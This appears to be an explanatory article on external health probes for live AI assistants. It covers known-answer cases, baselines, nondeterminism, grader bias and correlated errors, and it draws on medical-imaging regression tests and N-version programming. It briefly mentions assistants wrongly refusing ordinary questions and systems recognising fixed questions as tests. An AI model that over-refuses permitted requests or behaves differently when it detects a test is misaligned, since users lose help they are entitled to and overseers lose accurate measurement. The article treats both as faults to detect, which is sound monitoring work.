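# External Health Probes for AI Systems: Checking Live Outputs Against Known Test Cases

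## What an external probe does

An external health probe is a program that runs outside a live AI system and sends it inputs whose correct outputs are already known. It compares the replies with those outputs and raises an alarm when the results get worse. The technique comes from running websites and other online services, where engineers send artificial requests to their own systems to see what a customer would see. "Probe" can refer to the program or to a single request it sends.

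The main reason to use an external probe on an AI system is to catch silent failures, in which the system keeps responding normally but its answers are wrong or worse than before. For example, an insurer's website might have an assistant that finds the relevant pages of a customer's policy and passes them to a language model, rented from another company, that writes the reply. A customer with a burst pipe asks what her excess is, the part of a claim she has to pay herself. Her policy sets a general excess of £100 and a higher one of £350 for water damage. One morning the assistant starts wrongly telling customers with water damage that their excess is £100. The reply arrives in two seconds, in good English, with the code 200 that web servers use for success.

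The insurer's ordinary monitoring would show nothing wrong. Uptime is normal because the server still answers. Latency, the time a reply takes, is unchanged because a wrong figure takes no longer to write than a right one. The error rate counts failure codes, and there are none. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliability engineering, classes a success code with the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Monitoring the model's supplier in the usual way would not help either. Google's *Monitoring* recommends tracking the services a system depends on, since they can change when the system itself has not. It proposes measuring message size, latency and response codes. Latency and response codes would again be unchanged, and so would message size, because "£100" and "£350" are the same length.

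### One cycle of the probe

To catch the fault, the insurer has to send a question whose answer it knows. It creates a test customer in the live system, gives that customer the home policy described above, and writes a reference case. The case stores the question "A pipe burst in my kitchen. How much of the claim do I pay myself?" along with the property a healthy reply should have, which is that it gives the excess as £350. An employee takes that figure from the policy document. A collection of such stored answers is called the answer key.

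A scheduler starts each cycle, say every ten minutes. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, guidance from a Google research programme on software delivery, recommends a rate high enough to give confidence in the sample, but the affordable rate depends on the price of a request. Google's *Cloudprober* (2018), which introduces the company's open-source probing program, includes a sample configuration that sends a web request every five seconds and times out after one second. An assistant that takes two seconds to reply would fail every one of those probes, so the insurer's probe has to wait longer. It also has to run less often, because the insurer pays the model's owner for each reply.

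The request then follows the same route as a customer's, through the public address and the login to the insurer's own code, the document search and the rented model, and back. A probe that called the model directly would be simpler to build, but it would miss a fault in the document search, which may well be the source of the wrong excess (the search might be returning last year's edition of the policy). Where a single request doesn't imitate a customer closely enough, Google allows for a custom program that goes through several steps, such as creating a blog post and then opening it.

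The probe saves the full reply, along with the time, the duration and any version information the system returns. DORA recommends this because a snapshot of a failure helps engineers diagnose it. The grader, which can be a text rule, a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the reply passes. For this case, a rule that requires the sum of £350 and no other is enough. "For water damage you pay the first £350 of the claim" passes, and "Your excess is £100 and we cover the rest" fails.

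A single failure is weak evidence of a fault, because a language model sometimes makes mistakes even when the system is working properly. The program therefore compares recent results with a baseline recorded while the insurer believed the assistant was healthy. Suppose the burst-pipe case passed 196 of 200 runs in that period and has now failed seven of the last ten. The failure rate has risen from 2% to 70%, so the program alerts the engineer on duty. Deciding how large a drop in the pass rate should trigger an alert is a statistical problem. The program also needs to run outside the insurer's own systems, or one outage could take down both the assistant and its alarm.

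### Black-box and white-box monitoring

Engineers call this kind of checking black-box monitoring, which Google defines as "testing externally visible behavior as a user would see it." White-box monitoring uses data from inside the system, such as logs and internal counters. Google's teams use white-box monitoring heavily and black-box monitoring modestly, but they consider the latter critical.

The split exists because the two methods find different things. A black-box check detects a problem that is already reaching users, so it is a good reason to wake someone at night. Google calls it "fairly useless" for problems that are coming but have not yet arrived. Internal figures can show a disk filling up, or failures that users never notice because the software retries. Engineers also need these figures to find a problem's cause. The insurer's probe can show that customers are getting the wrong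 excess, but someone has to open the logs to learn which policy pages the document search sent to the model.

Google's advice is meant for a company that can inspect most of what it runs. The insurer can inspect its own code and document search, but not the rented model, whose weights and machines belong to someone else and which may change without notice. It can observe little of the model besides its behaviour, so black-box checks have to make up a larger share of its monitoring than Google describes.

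### Requests known to be good and known to be bad

Google's *Testing for Reliability*, the handbook's chapter on testing, describes three sets of requests to send: known bad requests, which should produce an error; known good requests that engineers can replay against the live service; and known good requests that they can't replay there. Requests in both good sets should work.

The burst-pipe question is a good request that is harmless to repeat. A request to open a claim is just as legitimate, but each repetition would add a fictitious claim to the insurer's records, so it belongs in a test environment. A known-bad request might ask for the excess on a policy number that does not exist, or on a policy that belongs to someone else. If the assistant gives an amount instead of declining, it has a fault that good requests alone would not have exposed. Unlike most conventional software, a language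 model may decline in prose, under the same success code as any other reply, so the probe also has to grade the text of a refusal.

Checking a working system against stored answers is an old practice in cryptography. *FIPS PUB 140-1*, a 1994 standard for encryption devices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a "known-answer" test each time a device powers up. The device runs each of its cryptographic functions on data whose correct output is already known, and passes if the output matches the stored answer. If it fails, it enters an error state and releases no data until the error clears. The practice is still current. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists a revision of the self-test guidance for the present version of the standard on 20 November 2026.

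The insurer's probe has a harder job than the cryptographic test. The device tests itself, whereas the probe runs outside the assistant and can only raise an alarm, so people must decide whether to switch the assistant off. The cryptographic test also has a fixed output to match, so a plain comparison is enough. That doesn't work for a question about an excess, because the assistant can word a reply containing the right figure in many ways.

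### Release tests and real traffic

The insurer presumably put the burst-pipe question to its assistant before launch, and it can do so again before every new version. Google argues that sending the same requests to the live service is still useful, because a release test probably used a fake version of the systems behind the service, and the real ones have their own release schedules. The combination live at any moment may therefore be one that nobody has tested.

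This is normal for the insurer. Its programmers may release new code every two weeks, but the product department edits policy documents whenever terms change, and the model's owner updates its servers on a schedule the insurer never sees. A release test covers only the new code and stops at deployment. Google also says that production probes "should never fail", and that a failure without a known reason means the site is likely broken. That standard works for conventional software but is too strict for a language model that gets a case wrong twice in a hundred runs when nothing is broken. The insurer's probe therefore needs a baseline error rate as well as an answer key.

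Real conversations contain what customers actually ask, but they are hard to score because nobody has looked up the right answers. Google describes testing as work on known data and monitoring as work on unknown user data, and a real customer's question about her excess is unknown user data. To score the reply, the insurer needs a person or another model to work out the answer, which costs money and introduces new errors. Complaints come late, because a customer who is wrongly told her excess is £100 has no reason to object until the insurer settles her claim.

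If scores on real conversations fall in the week after a storm, the assistant may have got worse, or customers may be asking harder questions. The probe sends the same burst-pipe question every ten minutes, so a change in its results cannot come from a change in what customers ask. But its coverage is narrow, and a pass on burst pipes is no evidence about how the assistant handles travel insurance. DORA describes black-box monitoring as a sampling method, and here the insurer has written the sample itself.

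### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the variation in a language model's replies is deliberate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. A small difference in an early token can lead to a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system where the same message may lead one run to ask a clarifying question and another to check the customer's account first.

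A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Customers cannot always control this setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

Replies can differ even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an openly available Qwen model gave 80 different replies when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

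Rounding can make a model answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Computers store the numbers in the model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded this effect on two tokens with similar probabilities. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, and the two replies differed from that point on.

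Researchers disagree about what changes the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how the chip schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this and attributes it to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the standard routines add numbers in a different order for different sizes. When the lab substituted routines that keep one order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation. The insurer's probe may therefore get different wording at noon and at three in the morning because of other customers' traffic.

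Hardware can also affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That set has only 30 problems, so three answers change the score by 10 points. On a larger mathematics set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The two models that did not write out long chains of reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on both sets. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites other work in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. For a short lookup like the insurer's, the wording probably changes much more often than the facts, but the baseline has to allow for both.

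An organisation that runs its own model can remove the numerical part of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for doing so with SGLang, a program for serving models. The insurer can't do this because it rents its model. Removing the numerical variation also wouldn't be enough, because the document search may return different pages from one run to the next, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model then receives different input.

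All this rules out the simplest grader, a check that the reply equals a stored text. In the Feynman experiment the commonest of the 80 texts appeared 78 times. A probe that had stored it as the correct output would have failed 922 of 1,000 replies from a system with nothing wrong with it. Cutting the comparison off just after the birthplace would have reduced that to eight, which at one run every ten minutes is still about one false failure a day from a single case. For the insurer, an equality check also gets the degree of error backwards:

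| Reply to the burst-pipe question | Same as the stored text? | Gives the excess as £350? |
|---|---|---|
| Your excess for water damage is £350. | Yes | Yes |
| You would pay the first £350 yourself. | No | Yes |
| Your excess for water damage is £100. | No | No |

The wrong reply differs from the stored text by two digits, while the correct paraphrase shares almost no words with it. A check loosened to accept near matches would therefore accept the wrong figure before it accepted the paraphrase. To avoid this, the reference case stores the £350 and allows any wording.

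## Choosing the reference cases

The burst-pipe case checks one fact. An assistant could pass it every time and still link to the wrong policy page, refuse a reasonable question or show one customer another customer's details. The insurer therefore needs several kinds of cases that test different parts of the system.

| Kind of case | Example | The reply passes if | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
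| One fixed answer | "A pipe burst in my kitchen. How much of the claim do I pay myself?" | It gives £350 and no other sum | The document search and the model |
| Required format | Any question about cover | The website's code can read it and finds an answer and a page link | The formatting instructions and the code that reads replies |
| Correct document | "Am I covered if my washing machine leaks?" | Its link leads to the water-damage page of the right edition | The document search and its index |
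| Correct tool call | "When does my policy renew?" | It gives the date in the test customer's record | The link between the model and the policy database |
| Must be refused | "What is the excess on my neighbour's policy?" | It declines and reveals nothing about that policy | Access checks, instructions and the model's training |
| Must not be refused | "How do burglars force patio doors, and which locks do you require?" | It states the lock requirement | Safety filters, which may react to the word "burglars" |
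| Several turns | "A pipe burst in my kitchen", then "How much of that do I pay?" | The second reply gives £350 | The handling of conversation history |

An external probe has no access to the assistant's tool calls, so the renewal case tests for them indirectly. The insurer gives the test customer a renewal date, say 17 March, that appears only in her record. If the reply gives that date, the assistant must have looked up her record. When a tool changes something, such as a phone number, the probe can check the record afterwards.

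The two refusal cases catch opposite faults, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the neighbour case and one that refuses nothing would pass the burglar case. Barking Iguana's *Catching a Regression After the Deploy, Not From the Complaints*, a blog post about monitoring AI assistants, recommends checking for both faults with a simple probe that rejects the model's stock "I don't have enough information" reply to questions the model should answer and requires that reply to one it shouldn't.

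These cases have to go through the whole assistant. Engineers call the software around a model its harness, which includes the instructions, the tools and the handling of conversation history. If the probe sends a case to the bare model, it has to supply everything the harness would have added. To ask about the burst pipe, it must include the policy page in the request, which leaves the document search untested. In the two-message case, it must resend the first message itself, so it no longer tests how the harness handles conversation history. Bare-model cases still help find the cause of a failure. If a case fails through the whole assistant but passes on the bare model, the fault is probably in the harness.

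Labelling each case by kind and topic also helps diagnose faults. Barking Iguana describes two faults in a fictional freight company's assistant. After a bad rebuild of the document index, answers about tariffs drift from the stored answers and their links break, while answers on other topics stay the same. After a switch to a newer model version, answers drift on every topic but the links still work. A single overall score could not distinguish these faults, though real faults may be harder to tell apart even with labels.

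### How hard a case should be

The best difficulty for a case depends on the fault. Suppose a fault ruins a fraction *f* of all requests, regardless of their content. For example, *f* is 0.1 if one server in ten cuts documents short. A case that normally passes with probability *p* now passes with probability *p*(1 − *f*), so its pass probability falls by *fp*. The probe has to detect that drop against random variation, and the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the drop by the standard deviation gives *f*√(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which grows as *p* approaches 1. Cases that the assistant almost always passes are therefore best for detecting this kind of fault.

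A different fault makes the model slightly less able, perhaps because its owner has compressed it to cut running costs. The model still gets easy questions right, and it was already getting the hardest ones wrong, so most of the change appears on the questions in between. An S-shaped curve is commonly used to describe the probability *p* of a correct answer: *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The curve's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small drop *δ* in ability lowers *p* by about *δp*(1 − *p*). Dividing that by the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), gives *δ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is one half.

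The table compares the two faults for *f* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.2. At these values, either fault lowers a 50% case by five percentage points.

| Normal pass rate | Noise of one run | Loss when 10% of requests fail | Loss ÷ noise | Loss when ability drops | Loss ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 5.0 points | 0.10 | 5.0 points | 0.10 |
| 90% | 30 points | 9.0 points | 0.30 | 1.8 points | 0.06 |
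| 98% | 14 points | 9.8 points | 0.70 | 0.4 points | 0.03 |

The number of runs needed to detect a loss is proportional to the inverse square of this ratio. By that measure, detecting the faulty server takes 49 times as many runs with the 50% case as with the 98% case. Detecting the drop in ability takes about 13 times as many runs with the 98% case as with the 50% case. The 49 is an overestimate, because the noise of the 98% case rises to 32 points once the server starts failing. Even then, its ratio is 0.30, three times that of the 50% case.

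The insurer doesn't know which fault will occur, so it needs both easy and hard cases. The burst-pipe question, which passes 98% of the time, is an easy one. A harder one might be "My holiday flat was empty for 40 days when a pipe burst. Am I covered, and what would I pay?" To answer, the assistant has to combine the rules on empty homes, the terms for second homes and the table of excesses. The insurer can find such cases by running each candidate many times while the assistant is healthy. A case that passes 30% or 70% of the time keeps more than 90% of the best possible ratio, so the pass rate doesn't need to be exactly half.

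A person should read each of these candidates, because a case can also pass half the time for a bad reason. For example, "What's my excess?" has two correct answers on the test customer's policy, £100 and £350, so a reference case that stores only one will fail whenever the assistant gives the other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists ambiguous questions as one of three main categories of invalid test item, along with wrong answer keys and grading faults. Inputs for which the model finds two next tokens almost equally likely are also sensitive to changes in the model, but a change they detect may not mean the model has got worse.

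The S-shaped curve also simplifies by treating ability as a single quantity. An update might make the model worse at reading tables and better at everything else, so the hard cases should draw on different skills.

### How cases go out of date

Suppose the insurer raises the water-damage excess from £350 to £400 for every policy that starts or renews after 1 January. The test customer's policy renews on 17 March, so the right answer changes to £400 on that date. If nobody updates the answer key, the probe will start failing an assistant that answers correctly. Worse, if the document search also keeps using the old edition, the assistant's answer will still match the key, and the case will pass while customers get the wrong figure. To prevent both problems, each case can store the page and edition its answer came from, and an employee can review the case whenever that page is edited.

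An answer key can also be wrong from the start, as often happens in public benchmarks, the fixed question sets researchers use to compare models. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, contain errors. It also notes that the team behind Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, revised 28 of its 89 tasks for a new version. *HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect of correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Across eight models, accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had errors.

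Copying a figure from a policy is easier than writing an exam question, but an employee can still read the wrong row and store the wrong answer. This does less harm to a probe than to a benchmark, because the probe compares the assistant with its own past results. If the stored answer is mistakenly £100, a healthy assistant fails the case almost every time, and the baseline includes those failures. The case therefore raises no false alarms, but it is useless for detecting faults because its pass rate is already near zero.

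The insurer can find most of these cases by reviewing everything a healthy assistant fails. *Jais 3* used a similar check on its benchmarks, collecting every question that at least one of the strongest models got wrong. In about half of the questions it removed, at least two judges blamed an incorrect stored answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts each apparent failure into an error by the model, the grader or the benchmark, and the insurer could use the same labels. But reviewing failures won't reveal an incorrect stored answer that the assistant happens to match. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written policies, describes errors that occurred both in generating the reference answers and in checking them. A second employee should therefore look up each answer without seeing what the first employee found.

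Finally, a case can end up in a model's training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and, for one of them, TruthfulQA, found 47% of the sampled questions online. Removing questions found online did not noticeably change model rankings, so the problem may matter little for comparing models. It matters more when probing a system that looks things up, because a model that has memorised £350 from the insurer's public policy booklet may give that figure even when the document search returns nothing. Questions about private details, such as the test customer's renewal date, are safer, especially if the insurer changes those details periodically.

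### Frozen and rotating sets

With a frozen set, a change in the score cannot come from a change in the questions. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology*, a guide for hospitals, recommends using the same reference data for every routine check and repeating the checks after downtime or a hardware change. But a frozen set covers only what its creators thought of at the start, and its cases gradually go out of date. Developers may also tune a system to a set they know well, and fixed questions are easier for the system to recognise as tests.

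One form of rotation avoids some of this without replacing any cases. Barking Iguana's design keeps 600 cases and runs 60 of them each hour, drawn from every category, so that each case runs at least once a day. This tests more cases for the same hourly cost. The hourly scores are less comparable, because one group of 60 may be harder than the next, but the program can correct for this by comparing each case with its own baseline.

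Replacing cases altogether is riskier. Google's handbook recommends turning every reported bug into a test, which gives the insurer a steady supply of new cases. If a complaint reveals that the assistant misread the rules on empty homes, the insurer can add that question to the set. Suppose the assistant passes 95% of the old cases and 88% of the new ones. If the insurer switches overnight, the seven-point drop will look like a fault. An insurer that expects a drop because the new questions are harder could overlook a real fault that began the same day.

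The insurer can avoid this confusion with an overlap period of, say, four weeks, during which it runs both sets but keeps using the old one for alarms. If the old set stays at 95%, the assistant has probably not changed, and 88% can serve as the new set's baseline. If both sets fall, something has gone wrong with the assistant, and the insurer should fix it and restart the overlap. After the switch, the program should compare the new set only with its own baseline. Adding seven points to convert its scores to the old scale would be misleading, because the sets differ in difficulty and the same fault would lower their scores by different amounts.

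The insurer can combine the two approaches. It might keep a core of frozen cases for long-term comparisons and replace a quarter of the rest every few months, overlapping the old and new cases each time. It must still correct core cases when policies change and set a new baseline for each corrected case.

### How hospitals use fixed patient cases

Hospitals face a similar problem, with higher stakes, when outside companies update the AI models they rely on. In radiotherapy, auto-contouring software outlines organs on a scan so that planners can limit the radiation those organs receive. To check an update, a hospital can rerun the software on past patients' scans and compare the results with outlines that doctors approved.

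In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) calls for at least 20 local cases per treatment protocol before first use. It suggests including some unusual ones, such as patients with metal implants or earlier surgery. It also says hospitals should re-run a library of test scans at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system, and add cases to the library gradually. The guidance sets no pass mark because experts have not agreed on one. Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein (2026) published a journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*.

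In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep-learning auto-segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe such a check at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. When the hospital upgraded its planning software in June 2025, they re-ran the scans they had used to approve the previous version. They had 18 scans each for the head and neck, the chest and the male pelvis, and 21 for the breast. Their measures included the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the doctors' outline to 1 for a perfect match. They compared the two versions on the same patients and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

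Most organs showed no significant change. The average Dice score for the jawbone rose from 0.87 to 0.89, while results for the left lung got slightly worse. Some of the significant results are probably due to chance, because the team ran so many tests. Seven of the 48 tests for the head and neck passed the 5% threshold, but two or three would have passed by chance even if nothing had changed.

The most serious failure was in one chest patient, for whom the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately, because a good average can hide them. The insurer should do the same with its refusal cases, so that even one reply revealing a neighbour's policy triggers an alert, whatever the overall pass rate.

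Barati and colleagues set no fixed tolerances, but Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) did in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality of an Updated Deep…*. At a Tokyo hospital, they ran three successive versions of a Siemens product on scans of 109 patients, covering 28 organs. They compared each new version's outlines with the previous version's and flagged an organ if the average Dice score was below 0.99, the average distance between the outlines was above 0.05 cm, or the largest distance averaged more than 0.2 cm. They then compared only the flagged organs with the doctors' outlines.

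This flagged nine organs. Compared with the doctors' outlines, the new version did better on the brain and bladder and worse on the rectum. The rectum's average Dice score stayed at 0.85, but its largest error rose from 1.16 cm to 5.68 cm because, in one of 25 patients, the new version outlined a separate patch that was not rectum. The team also tried looser tolerances of 0.9, 0.2 cm and 1.0 cm, which would have missed the change to the bladder. The insurer could use the same two-step method by comparing the sums and page links in new replies with those in old ones, then having an employee check only the cases that changed.

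The rectum error also shows that a small set can miss failures. If a failure affects one patient in 25, a set of 20 scans has a 44% chance of containing no example of it. In hospitals, a clinician also reviews every outline before treatment and corrects it if needed, whereas nobody corrects the insurer's replies before customers read them. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* used the clinicians' corrections to check live performance, comparing the software's outlines with the final approved ones for 1,255 patients over 18 months.

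Small sets are also common for other kinds of scan. Developers re-run *EASE*, a tool that measures brain tumours, on 20 reference scans after every update. They can release the new version if the results don't change. Otherwise, a specialist has to grade the results again, and a change of more than 25% in any accepted tumour volume counts as substantial.

An update that improves a model can also cause trouble if it shifts the model's scores. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a tuberculosis screening product on the same 2,708 people's chest X-rays and checked the results against laboratory tests. The software gives each X-ray a score, and a clinic sends anyone above a chosen threshold for further testing. The newer version was slightly better at ranking people with tuberculosis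 above those without it, but it also generally gave higher scores. At the old threshold of 0.217, it correctly cleared 23.1% of people without tuberculosis, down from 45.8%, and the number of people sent for testing rose by 36%. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought the share correctly cleared back up to 43.2%, while the software still caught 90% of cases. The insurer would need to adjust its threshold in the same way if its assistant used a confidence score to decide when to hand a customer over to a person.

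## Grading the answers without sharing the model's errors

A text rule can grade the burst-pipe case by searching for "£350", because the right answer is a single sum. Many of the insurer's other cases need a different grader. Searching for a fixed string cannot establish whether a reply about patio doors states the lock requirement correctly, or whether a reply that politely refuses still reveals something about the neighbour's policy. The choice of grader matters because its errors can look like faults in the assistant or hide real ones.

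| Grader | What it can judge | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fixed strings, such as a policy number | Rejects correct answers in other words |
| Format check | Whether the website's code can read the reply | Accepts a well-formed reply with the wrong figure |
| Running generated code | A formula or program the assistant wrote, tried on inputs with known results | Accepts code that goes wrong only on inputs nobody tried |
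| Comparison with a database | An excess or a renewal date | Goes wrong when the record is out of date |
| A person | Almost anything, including tone and completeness | Is slow and costly, and two people may disagree |
| Another language model | Most of what a person can judge, within seconds | Accepts fluent wrong answers, above all ones it would give itself |

Rules make crude mistakes, but they make them consistently. The burst-pipe rule requires £350 and no other sum, so it wrongly rejects "You pay £350, not the usual £100" and wrongly accepts "We pay the first £350 and you pay the rest." If the assistant writes such replies at a steady rate, the baseline already includes the resulting errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested rules of this kind on tasks that AI agents carried out on phones and found that they gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time.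 They were right in 98.6% of the cases they passed, but they missed 13% of the real successes. Agents trained on the rules' verdicts still did better than agents trained on verdicts from any of three language models.

InfoQ's November 2026 comparison, *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, supports the same conclusion. It covered six kinds of check that developers add to make a language model's output more reliable. Deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same input, beat paid models. Voting and self-correction did not raise accuracy and only held back doubtful records. That is disappointing for a product, but a probe never has to repair an answer, so the useful result for the insurer is the advantage of deterministic checks.

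A language model can even be less accurate than a simple rule at a check the rule can perform. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers asked a model to check whether certain banned words appeared in a text, and it began to flag words that merely had a related meaning. The researchers audited 18 of its disputed verdicts and found 16 defective, mistakes that a plain text search would not have made.

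The insurer should therefore use rules wherever a rule can decide, and use a model only for the rest. It can also simplify the model's task by asking "Does this reply say that patio doors need a key-operated lock?" instead of "Is this a good answer about patio doors?" The model can then answer from the reply alone, without knowledge of the policy.

### How a lenient grader hides a fault

Suppose the insurer has a second language model grade the open-ended replies, and this judge accepts every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones. While the assistant is healthy, 950 of every 1,000 replies are right. The judge passes all 950 and 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 98%. Then a fault cuts the assistant's accuracy to 85%. The judge now passes 850 right replies and 90 of the 150 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 94%. Accuracy has fallen by ten points, but the pass rate has fallen by only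 four.

The same arithmetic works for any judge. Call the true accuracy *θ*. The judge's sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The observed pass rate is then

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

When *θ* falls, *p* falls by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 times as much. This multiplier, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Here *J* is 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. Random variation also shrinks, because a pass rate near 100% varies less, but not enough to offset the smaller drop in *p*. The probe therefore needs about 2.7 times as many runs to detect this fault as it would with a perfect judge.

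A judge that rejects good answers causes the same problem as one that accepts bad ones. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) checked a judge against human labels on 292 attempts to combine conflicting changes to a program. The judge accepted none of the bad attempts but only 64.6% of the good ones. The paper treats wrongful acceptance as the fatal error, which is reasonable for a published score because a strict judge can only understate it. For a probe, both errors matter equally. With this judge, a fall in true accuracy from 95% to 85% would appear as a smaller fall, from about 61% to 55%.

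### How a grader inherits the system's errors

The 60% in the example is an average over all kinds of wrong answers. A given fault produces a particular kind, and the judge may accept nearly all answers of that kind. This can happen in at least three ways.

The judge may come from the same model family as the assistant. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, explains that such models often share training data and gaps in knowledge. The judge may then give high marks to an answer containing an error that the whole family misses.

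To save time, an employee might build the answer key by putting 500 questions to the assistant and storing its replies as correct. If the assistant already misreads the rules on empty homes, the key will contain the same error and the assistant will pass. A later update that fixes the error will then set off the alarm.

The judge may also repeat the assistant's error because both read the same faulty document. Suppose the insurer lets the judge check replies against the pages that the assistant's document search returns. If the search returns last year's edition, which lists a £100 excess for water damage, the assistant will answer £100 and the judge will mark it correct. A judge from another company would do the same, because £100 is the figure on the page. The insurer can prevent this by having the judge check replies against the answer key, which lists the correct excess of £350. A network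 outage that disables both the assistant and the judge is a separate problem, which concerns where the probe runs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Checking a model's answers against a separately built system may help avoid shared errors. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to do this for ordinary software with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer wins. The expected gain depends on the programs failing independently. If two independent programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, they fail together only once in a million. Some engineers also proposed using the method for testing, treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. A probe that uses a second model's answers as its key also relies on the two systems failing independently.

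*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

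Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

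Algirdas Avizienis, an originator of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method close to UCLA's, had one of the critics on its team, and also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't settle how professionals would have done, since all of these experiments used students.

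In Knight and Leveson's data, majority votes among three programs failed in 0.004% of runs, against 0.07% for a single program. Voting helped a great deal, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, nearly 40 times lower.

The same pattern appears when AI agents write the programs instead of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469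 times and the worst trio 419 times, as one would expect if voting removes errors unique to one program but leaves the shared ones.

### Shared errors between language models

Language models that grade one another resemble those programs, except that their builders draw on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked at random among three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

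Using models from different companies made little difference. In the 71-model set, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In the larger set, the gap was about 7 points. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies.

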